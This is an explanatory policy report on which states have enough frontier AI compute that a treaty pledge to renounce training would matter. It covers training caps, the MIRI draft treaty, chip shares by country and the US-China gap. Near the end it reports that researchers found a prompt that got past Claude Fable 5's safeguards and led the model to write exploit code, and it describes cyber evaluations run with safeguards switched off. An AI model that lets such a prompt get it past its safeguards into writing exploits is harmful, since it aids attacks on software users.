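# Which states have frontier AI capacity whose renunciation would matter

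## Frontier AI and the pledge to renounce it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. Under some proposals for an international AI regime, states would give up this work by making a renunciation pledge, a binding promise that neither the state nor anyone on its territory will train AI models above an agreed limit. A few states would have to cancel work already under way, while others would be promising not to do something they could not have done anyway. Telling these groups apart requires knowing what it takes to build a frontier model and where the limit would be set.

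### Training, inference and what a frontier model takes

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training finds these numbers. A computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Developers usually begin with pre-training on an enormous general dataset, then do a shorter round of post-training, which teaches the model to do things like follow instructions or write code. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter is using inference, and so is a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers.

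The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for comparison, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, on fairly optimistic assumptions. At that pace, the largest runs of 2026, at about 10^27 FLOP, would take sixteen chips two thousand years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, sees economic reasons to keep any run under about nine months, so a developer who wants a much bigger run has to use more chips.

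Those chips also have to exchange data constantly during training. Each handles some of the examples or part of the model, and they must combine their results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection leaves very expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore usually pack tens of thousands of chips into one site or join a few sites with very fast links. Inference requires less communication because chips serving different users exchange little data. Scher and colleagues propose using this difference for enforcement, because with 2025 methods, chips on low-bandwidth cables can answer requests but cannot do large-scale training.

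Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta alone could complete 23 training runs a month, each the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Chips are the easiest ingredient to count, but a state needs others:

- Power. The biggest new sites draw around a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The fastest planned construction time for one is twelve months, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.
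- Data. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) relays figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, in which the datasets for large language models double every eight months and the electricity for training doubles every year.
- Researchers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that the people critical to frontier work number only in the hundreds.
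- Money. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, by Epoch AI's account, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2024 most of the computing that OpenAI spent on research and development went to experiments and not to final training runs.

A government that could pay for only one very large training run would still lack the experiments that developers use to decide what to run.

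### What a state would get for its promise

Most of these proposals are modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the preamble affirmed that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be open to all parties. In return for renouncing frontier AI, states could receive access to AI services and chips, a share of the economic gains, or security.

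The value of access depends on who else abstains. Under an NPT-like arrangement, in which the leading states continue frontier development and the rest renounce it, an abstaining state could hope to rent models that keep getting better. If every state abstains, the only models available are today's and any that developers can still train below the limit.

Shared benefits are the vaguest part of the offer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions benefit sharing and scientific collaboration only as possible components of an agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, provides for helping member states with beneficial uses of safe AI, but the money would come from voluntary contributions, which governments could not count on as income.

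Security means, first of all, assurance that rivals have stopped too, verified by inspectors. This is probably the most valuable item for a state that takes the dangers of AI seriously and close to worthless for one that does not. Security also depends on whether the stronger party keeps its word. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of Britain and Canada, which helped the United States build the atomic bomb but after the war had no part in decisions and no access to the weapon.

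### A worked text: the MIRI draft

The most detailed text available is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which holds that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would probably kill everyone. The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would have to abstain like everyone else, whereas the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

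Nobody can tell in advance how capable a model will turn out, so the draft limits the size of training runs instead.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |

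Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses and deliberately set them low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times the draft's limit. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. The ban would therefore also cover developers that are clearly not at the frontier today.

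Besides the training limits, any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days, though its owner could keep it. Parties would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. On the historical trend, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so with a limit on training alone, developers could build increasingly capable models without exceeding it.

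Parties may still run existing models, including ChatGPT. They may also train small models and develop AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. They may apply for exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars. Chip factories may keep producing under supervision.

States that stay out would fare much worse. By default, parties would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need authorisation to sell them even sophisticated processors not designed for AI. These states could still rent computing power from parties' data centres under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues mention cutting that off as a further step, along with remote access to the models themselves. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, lists measures against a state that tried to build superintelligence, ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort,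 targeted cyber or military action. A state with no training programme would therefore lose its supply of chips by refusing to join, when joining would only require it to give up a training run it was never going to attempt.

Joining has another drawback, which has little to do with the limit. The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto, so a laboratory in Seoul or Paris would need approval from both before starting even a medium-sized run. (The version on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same training thresholds but a council of fifteen, ten of them elected.) The promise is not necessarily permanent, either. A party to the MIRI draft could leave with twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to prevent it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. Finke, writing about a similar agreement, recommends four months'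 notice so that signatories have time to react if an outsider starts to catch up, though a state that can leave in four months has given up less than one that needs a year.

### Three places to draw the line

The training limit can be separated from the rest of such a package, and what a state gives up depends heavily on where the limit is set.

The low cap is a pledge not to train models with more than 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft.

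The middle cap is a pledge not to go above 10^25 FLOP. The number comes from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk. The Act puts extra duties on the developers of such models but does not ban them. MIRI's summary cites an estimate of about 30 models above the line as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Such counts are rough because many developers publish too little for a direct estimate, in which case Epoch AI infers the amount of computing from a model's test scores.

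The frontier cap is a pledge not to train on the scale of the largest runs of 2026. The best current figure for that scale is 10^27 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in the October newsletter post *AI*, relays a New York Times count of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before that model, the largest run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26. The newer number is a press figure and could be off by a factor of two, but that would matter little here because the frontier cap is a thousand times the low one.

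The caps are fixed, but training runs keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the frontier cap will be a fifth of the size of the largest runs by the end of 2027, and a state that gave up nothing by signing in 2026 might be giving something up a year or two later. Better methods would reduce what signatories give up. If an agreement capped training but left research alone, and the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, developers under the low cap could match a present-day 10^25 model after about two years and a present-day 10^27 model after a little more than six. On those assumptions, the pledge is closer to a delay than to a renunciation. Finke likewise argues that better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under a cap. With a research ban like MIRI's,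 the delay could last far longer.

None of the three caps forbids using AI. A state that accepts even the lowest cap can still buy AI services from abroad, run open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone may download) and use AI in its hospitals, schools and armed forces. It gives up making large models of its own.

### The cost test and the effect test

Arguments about AI treaties tend to conflate whether a state gives anything up by making a pledge with whether the pledge benefits the rest of the world.

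A state passes the cost test if the pledge makes it stop or forgo something it would otherwise have done. A funded project with chips on order counts as something it would have done, but a minister's speech about national greatness in AI counts only if money and people back it.

A state passes the effect test if its abstention changes how fast frontier AI advances, where it advances or who advances it. This test is harder to pass because the hardware is so concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving some 18% for all other countries together. States with small shares can still matter if an agreement has to leave nowhere for frontier development to continue, and experts disagree about how many states an agreement would need.

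Meridia, an invented country of eight million people, has bought a few thousand chips and hired sixty researchers to train a model in the national language next spring, with 5×10^24 FLOP. Under the low cap, Meridia must cancel the project after spending the money, and the researchers will probably emigrate, so its pledge clearly passes the cost test. But its model would have been about the size of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI has already released. No leading developer will slow down for lack of Meridia's results, so the pledge fails the effect test. Under the middle cap, the project is legal and goes ahead, so the pledge fails both tests. Even under the low cap, Meridia's researchers could still adapt an existing open-weight model to their language, with up to 10^23 FLOP if the rules follow the MIRI draft.

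## How to measure what a state would give up

### From operations to chips

The caps limit the size of a training run, but governments and companies buy chips. One multiplication connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes to useful work. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and 40% is a fair assumption for a large run that goes well. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it completes about 4 × 10^14. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 contributes about 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing a training limit by this figure gives the number of chips a developer would need to reach the limit in that time.

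A real site gives a rough idea of the power and money involved. Epoch AI puts the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, used as a common unit for different chips.) That is about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the cost of the buildings.

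| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (low cap) | 290 | 0.5 MW | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (middle cap) | 2,900 | 5 MW | $150 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 46 MW | $1.5 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP (frontier cap) | 290,000 | 460 MW | $15 billion |

A well-funded university could buy the equipment to reach the low cap. Meridia, the invented country with a few thousand chips, would need about 1,450 of them for its language model. At the high end, no single site could have finished a 10^27 run in 100 days before June 2025, when the largest reached 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

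A developer that trains for longer needs fewer chips. A little more than 100 H100s would reach the low cap in nine months. The MIRI draft allows at most 16 outside a monitored facility, and those would take five years at the same rate. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work. All of these numbers are for one successful run and include no compute for experiments.

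### What the chip count leaves out

Newer chips are the easiest complication to handle. Epoch AI's cluster tables count one Nvidia GB200 chip as 2.5 H100s, so a training run of 10^27 operations takes about 116,000 GB200s. But the conversion depends on the kind of arithmetic. The same tables list a cluster as performing twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who manages to train with 8-bit numbers might need only half as many chips.

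Inference capacity also depends on the speed of memory and of the links between chips. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

This also affects training because of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than in pre-training, so 40% is probably too high for this stage. Chips at scattered sites can also share this work, so the developer needs fewer in one place. A treaty's wording would determine whether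 its cap covers this computing, and a treaty that counted only pre-training would leave a large gap.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, 290 chips will do in two years what 2,600 do now.

A state can also skip pre-training and start from an open-weight model. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A state with a few hundred chips gains far more from adapting such a model than from training its own, so it would lose less by giving up the right to train than you would expect from its chip count.

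### Where the chips are

Governments do not publish counts of AI chips. The newest estimate of who has them, which Epoch AI released in October 2026, uses customs records of shipments from Taiwan. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so these records show roughly where the chips end up. Epoch adds production data for the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that this method gives shares since 2022 of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China.

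Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the concentration is increasing. It also reported that China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and export controls keep the best ones out. The average chip in China is thus about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

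Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Someone relying only on Malaysia's records would place most of those servers in the wrong country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty alone could put China's share a few points above or below 10%.

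Many writers instead say that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's AI computing power. This figure comes from Epoch AI's older database of computing clusters, which is the subject of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In May 2025, about three-quarters of the cluster performance in that database was in the United States and 15% was in China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy still used the May 2025 share for the United States a year later in *The Compute Coalition* (2026). *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives 75% and 15% as estimates for 2025–26.

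The cluster data is incomplete as well as dated. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers just 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, and coverage is weakest where owners publish least. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data up to July 2025, told readers to treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The customs method also counts chips whose owners never announced them, so it is the better basis for comparing countries. It leaves 18% for the rest of the world, almost twice the 10% that the older figure implies.

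There is much less evidence on how that 18% divides among countries. Using the old cluster data, MUFG puts the European Union below 5%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. They know of no major AI chip concentration operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea as of June 2026.

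### A ranking that counted unbuilt sites

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by TRG Datacenters, nevertheless ranked South Korea fourth, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents. It ranked the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second, with 23.1 million, and China seventh, with 400,000, a third of India's total. Going by this list, the UAE's signature on a treaty would matter more than fifty times as much as China's.

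The UAE's figure alone, 23.1 million H100-equivalents, is larger than the world total of just over 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026. It is also inconsistent with the 188,000 chips that TRG lists for the UAE on the same page, because each chip would have to equal more than 120 H100s.

TRG took its data from Epoch AI's cluster database, which lists both existing and planned sites and labels the planned ones. Adding up only the large planned sites gives totals close to TRG's for five countries.

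| Country | TRG's total (H100-equivalents) | Large planned sites in Epoch AI's database | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 22.5 million | 2029–2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | 2028–2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 2027 |

TRG apparently counted the plans as if the chips were already running. For many of these sites, Epoch had no chip count either and guessed the computing power from the announced electricity supply and completion date. That would explain why so few chips were listed with so much computing power. Epoch's notes also describe a 2.5 million project in the UAE as part of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is listed at 20 million, so TRG may have counted some capacity twice. China fell to seventh because its companies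 and government reveal little about their existing clusters or their plans.

Plans matter for the cost test if they are backed by funding and contracts. They belong in a separate column from existing chips, which is how the Federal Reserve's staff handled them.

### One total for the world

Turning shares into numbers of chips requires a world total, and the published totals differ a lot. Epoch AI bases its total on chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes the dataset, which adds up shipments from the major chip designers. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. The January 2026 figure was a little over 15 million H100-equivalents, but it included sales only up to September 2025. The web tool *AI Compute Growth Simulator* repeats this figure.

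According to another Epoch figure, cited in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), more than 60 very large data centres together held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents.

Growth accounts for most of the difference. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 15 million in September 2025 would become 37 million by mid-2026. But that average includes an exceptional 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the amount added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. The quarterly amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At the 2.6-fold annual growth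 in raw capacity that Epoch reported in November 2026, the mid-2026 total would be 31 million.

China's stock offers a rough check on the world total. Epoch estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies that China had about 2 million in all. If that was 10% of the world's stock, the world had about 20 million, and six more months of growth at either rate would bring the total to between 32 and 36 million.

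Liang's 44 million is the outlier, because the total would have had to triple in nine months to reach it, faster than any of Epoch's growth rates allows. A likely explanation is that the 12 million includes chips for sites still under construction, which Liang's count of data centres also includes, while the 27% covers only chips in operation. Epoch may also have revised its earlier totals upwards.

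The best single estimate of the world's computing power in mid-2026 is therefore about 35 million H100-equivalents, though it could be off by about 5 million in either direction. One percent of that is 350,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a 100-day run at the frontier cap requires.

| Location | Share of world computing power | H100-equivalents, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 25 million |
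| China | about 10% | 3.5 million |
| All other countries | about 18% | 6.3 million |
| Major known sites in Europe (part of the 18%) | under 2% | under 700,000 |

The world total will probably be about 60 million by the end of 2026, so dividing a country's December stock by the mid-year world total would overstate its share.

The countries outside the United States and China together have enough chips, in theory, for about twenty training runs of 10^27 FLOP at once. But the chips are spread over many sites and owners and are mostly in use for other work. Host countries often have little say over how the chips are used.

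### Territory and control

*AI supply chain country report* (2026), by Liu and Turobov of the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, distinguishes two ways a country can take part in the AI supply chain. A position is headquarters-linked if a firm based in the country supplies the product or service, even if production takes place abroad. A position is territorial if the activity happens within the country, whoever owns the firm. Switzerland holds nine positions through companies headquartered there and one through activity on its territory. Vietnam holds one through its own firms and four through its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

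Customs data record the country chips are shipped to, which may not be the home country of the companies that own or use them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, some of it in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceX's AI business, but Epoch lists Anthropic as its user. Current American export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, and those chips appear in another country's total.

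A third way to count is by the developer's country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in another Epoch database, with data up to August 2026. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. Developers from the other countries, which have 18% of the world's chips, have therefore done almost no frontier training.

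A renunciation pledge binds everyone on a state's territory, so a host government can promise that an American tenant will not train large models there. The tenant would probably move the training to another country and use the local chips for inference. The host would lose little, and the model would still get built. A state with its own developer and few chips could sign while its developer kept training on a cluster rented abroad, unless the pledge covered that as well. To cover both cases, the pledge would have to apply to both the state's territory and its companies.

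### Five kinds of cost

The most direct loss would be the work of a company or public laboratory that already trains models above the cap. The pledge would end its next project and probably much of its business, and its best researchers may leave for a country that has not signed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Few states have a developer close to that size, but under the low cap even a modest laboratory would have to stop.

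Committed investment covers chips on order, power contracts and half-finished buildings. Most of this keeps its value under a pledge, because the same chips can do inference. The loss is the difference between what the owner expected to earn from training and what other customers will pay, plus any income missed while the site stands idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, or just over 5% of its value. Scaling from New Carlisle, such a site has about 64,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If a pledge left it empty for a year while the owner looked for new tenants, the owner would lose a substantial sum but keep most of the site's value.

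A state with no developer and no large project may still want to keep the option of entering later. Dozens of governments could find the $15 million for chips and buildings to reach the low cap, so a pledge at that level takes an option away from almost everyone, though it is worth very little to most of them. At the frontier cap, the same items cost about $15 billion, and very few states could use the option. For the cost test, an option counts only when a state has money and researchers ready for it, because otherwise every country would pass.

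Domestic models also protect a state from being cut off by a foreign supplier, as happened in June 2026, when an American order cut off access to models. A government that relies on rented models for its hospitals or its army has good reason to want a fallback, but the fallback does not have to be at the frontier. An open-weight model stored on domestic servers cannot be withdrawn from abroad, and all three caps allow a state to run one. A state that takes the pledge loses the ability to replace that model with a better one of its own once it falls behind. That loss is larger if foreign companies stop publishing their best models, or if the agreement also restricts further training of old ones, as the MIRI draft does.

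Of the things a state would give up, standing is the hardest to measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. This seems doubtful for a country that hosts only foreign-owned chips, given Liu and Turobov's warning about control, although a host can at least attach conditions to permits and electricity. A government that has spent years presenting its country as an AI power would also lose face by signing. It would probably lose more under an NPT-like treaty, which exempts a few states, than under the MIRI draft, which also binds the United States and China. Signing early might even raise the standing of a small state with no AI programme.

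## The United States and China

Companies in the United States and China do nearly all frontier training, so these two countries are the standard for judging every other state's pledge to renounce it. American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese developers follow some months behind with a fraction of the chips.

### The American developers

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-equipped American developers could use at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are rough because both also run recommendation systems on their chips, and Google rents many of its own to customers.

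| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | Google |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1 million | Meta |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | its own sites in Memphis |

Together they had about 6.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly 40% of the AI computing power then running worldwide. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, sets the frontier cap. A run at that cap takes 290,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. OpenAI could have done almost six such runs at once if it had stopped serving customers and running experiments.

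Individual sites are also very large. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, where Anthropic rents capacity, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has grown since. Anthropic also pays its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, which xAI plans to expand to about 1.4 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. By Epoch AI's count, the five big American chip owners increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Under an American pledge, developers would lose their next models, but owners could still rent out chips for inference and other work, which already takes up much of their capacity.

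### China's distance from the frontier

China has many AI developers but no lasting leader. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are among the best known, and all four have published open-weight models.

On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

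In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, made many people doubt those figures. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that K3 came just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were only weeks old, on a popular index of benchmarks. K3 beat both at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, in a report quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

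K3 did much worse on harder tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best models at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the details. The testers set the models to attack 41 recent flaws in a browser engine. The best closed models managed to run code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results.)

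Moonshot's K3 was apparently closer to the frontier on popular benchmarks than in difficult work. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi gives two likely reasons: Moonshot ran the benchmarks at maximum effort, and it trained K3 partly by distillation, or learning from a stronger model's outputs. The same post puts K3 six months behind the frontier overall.

A lag of six or seven months is also a reasonable estimate for late 2026. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about that far behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The gap could widen again. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

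### Where China gets its chips

China as a whole had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of what the five American developers were using. Assuming China's own five largest developers had a third of the national total, the five American developers would have had about ten times as much computing capacity. Any chips that Chinese developers rent abroad would narrow the gap.

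China has just over 5% of the world's computing power through legal imports and domestic production, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Smuggled chips add about 3%, which brings the total close to the 10% that Epoch estimates with its customs-based method.

Huawei is China's main producer of AI chips and has overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest legal source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed. But Blablová and Rahman find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, so much of Huawei's output probably goes to other customers. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, Huawei's output for the year would be enough for about 0.5 to 1.5 runs of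 100 days each at the frontier cap.

That estimate may be too low. If China had 10% of the world's computing power in mid-2026, it must have added about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in six months, more than Huawei could have supplied at the estimated rate. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, rates Huawei's potential much higher, calculating that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But the factories have other customers, and a die still needs memory and packaging before it is a working chip.

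Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two separate estimates of chip smuggling into a figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents. The first, based on indictments and press investigations of chips that had left legitimate supply chains, is about 530,000 up to the end of 2025. The second, based on the number of dealers inside China and their sales, is about 700,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to rule on most of them. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected.

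These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The American Action Forum reports that export controls have begun to cover remote cloud services.

China's hardware therefore depends heavily on American policy. In 2025 the Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and smuggling stopped. If Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A, a chip designed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four.

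### If either country abstained

If the United States alone took the pledge, the most capable new models would soon come from China. Frontier development would fall back by about seven months, then continue with far fewer chips and without stronger American models to distil. The size of the slowdown would depend on American chip exports. If Washington still let Nvidia sell freely to China, Chinese developers could buy much of the hardware that their American competitors no longer needed.

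If China alone took the pledge, the leading developers would carry on. But Counterpoint finds no Western open-weight model as capable as K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so people worldwide who run such models would lose their best source of new ones. A Chinese pledge would also weaken a common argument in Washington against restraint. The administration fears losing its edge over China, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But American companies would still compete with each other, so a slowdown is far from certain.

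The United States has far more money at stake. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, Brookings reports, while Alibaba plans about $53 billion over three years. Much of the American hardware would keep its value for inference, but developers would struggle to sustain their growth if they could not train better models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, during a surge in demand for coding and agents.

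Anthropic also argues that if China took the lead, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and the argument applies only to a unilateral pledge. If the pledge also binds China, the United States gives up its lead without another country taking it. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause, according to Chatham House.

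China would probably lose less than the United States. Brookings finds Chinese policymakers and companies more interested in efficient models and in spreading AI through the economy, and the caps allow both. China might gain from a joint frontier cap, because its developers could keep advancing until they reached the limit, while American developers would already be there.

### The June 2026 directive

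Other countries already get their most capable models from the United States and China, and a state that pledged to renounce frontier AI could not try to end that dependence. In June 2026 the American government cut off access to two of those models in a single evening.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software against attack. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

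The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence before supplying a particular product. The United States had long controlled chip exports. In January 2025 it also announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but a new administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski say the government had never before enforced export controls on access to a running model.

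Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a prompt that got past Fable's safeguards. Given that prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. This is the company's own account, and the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail.

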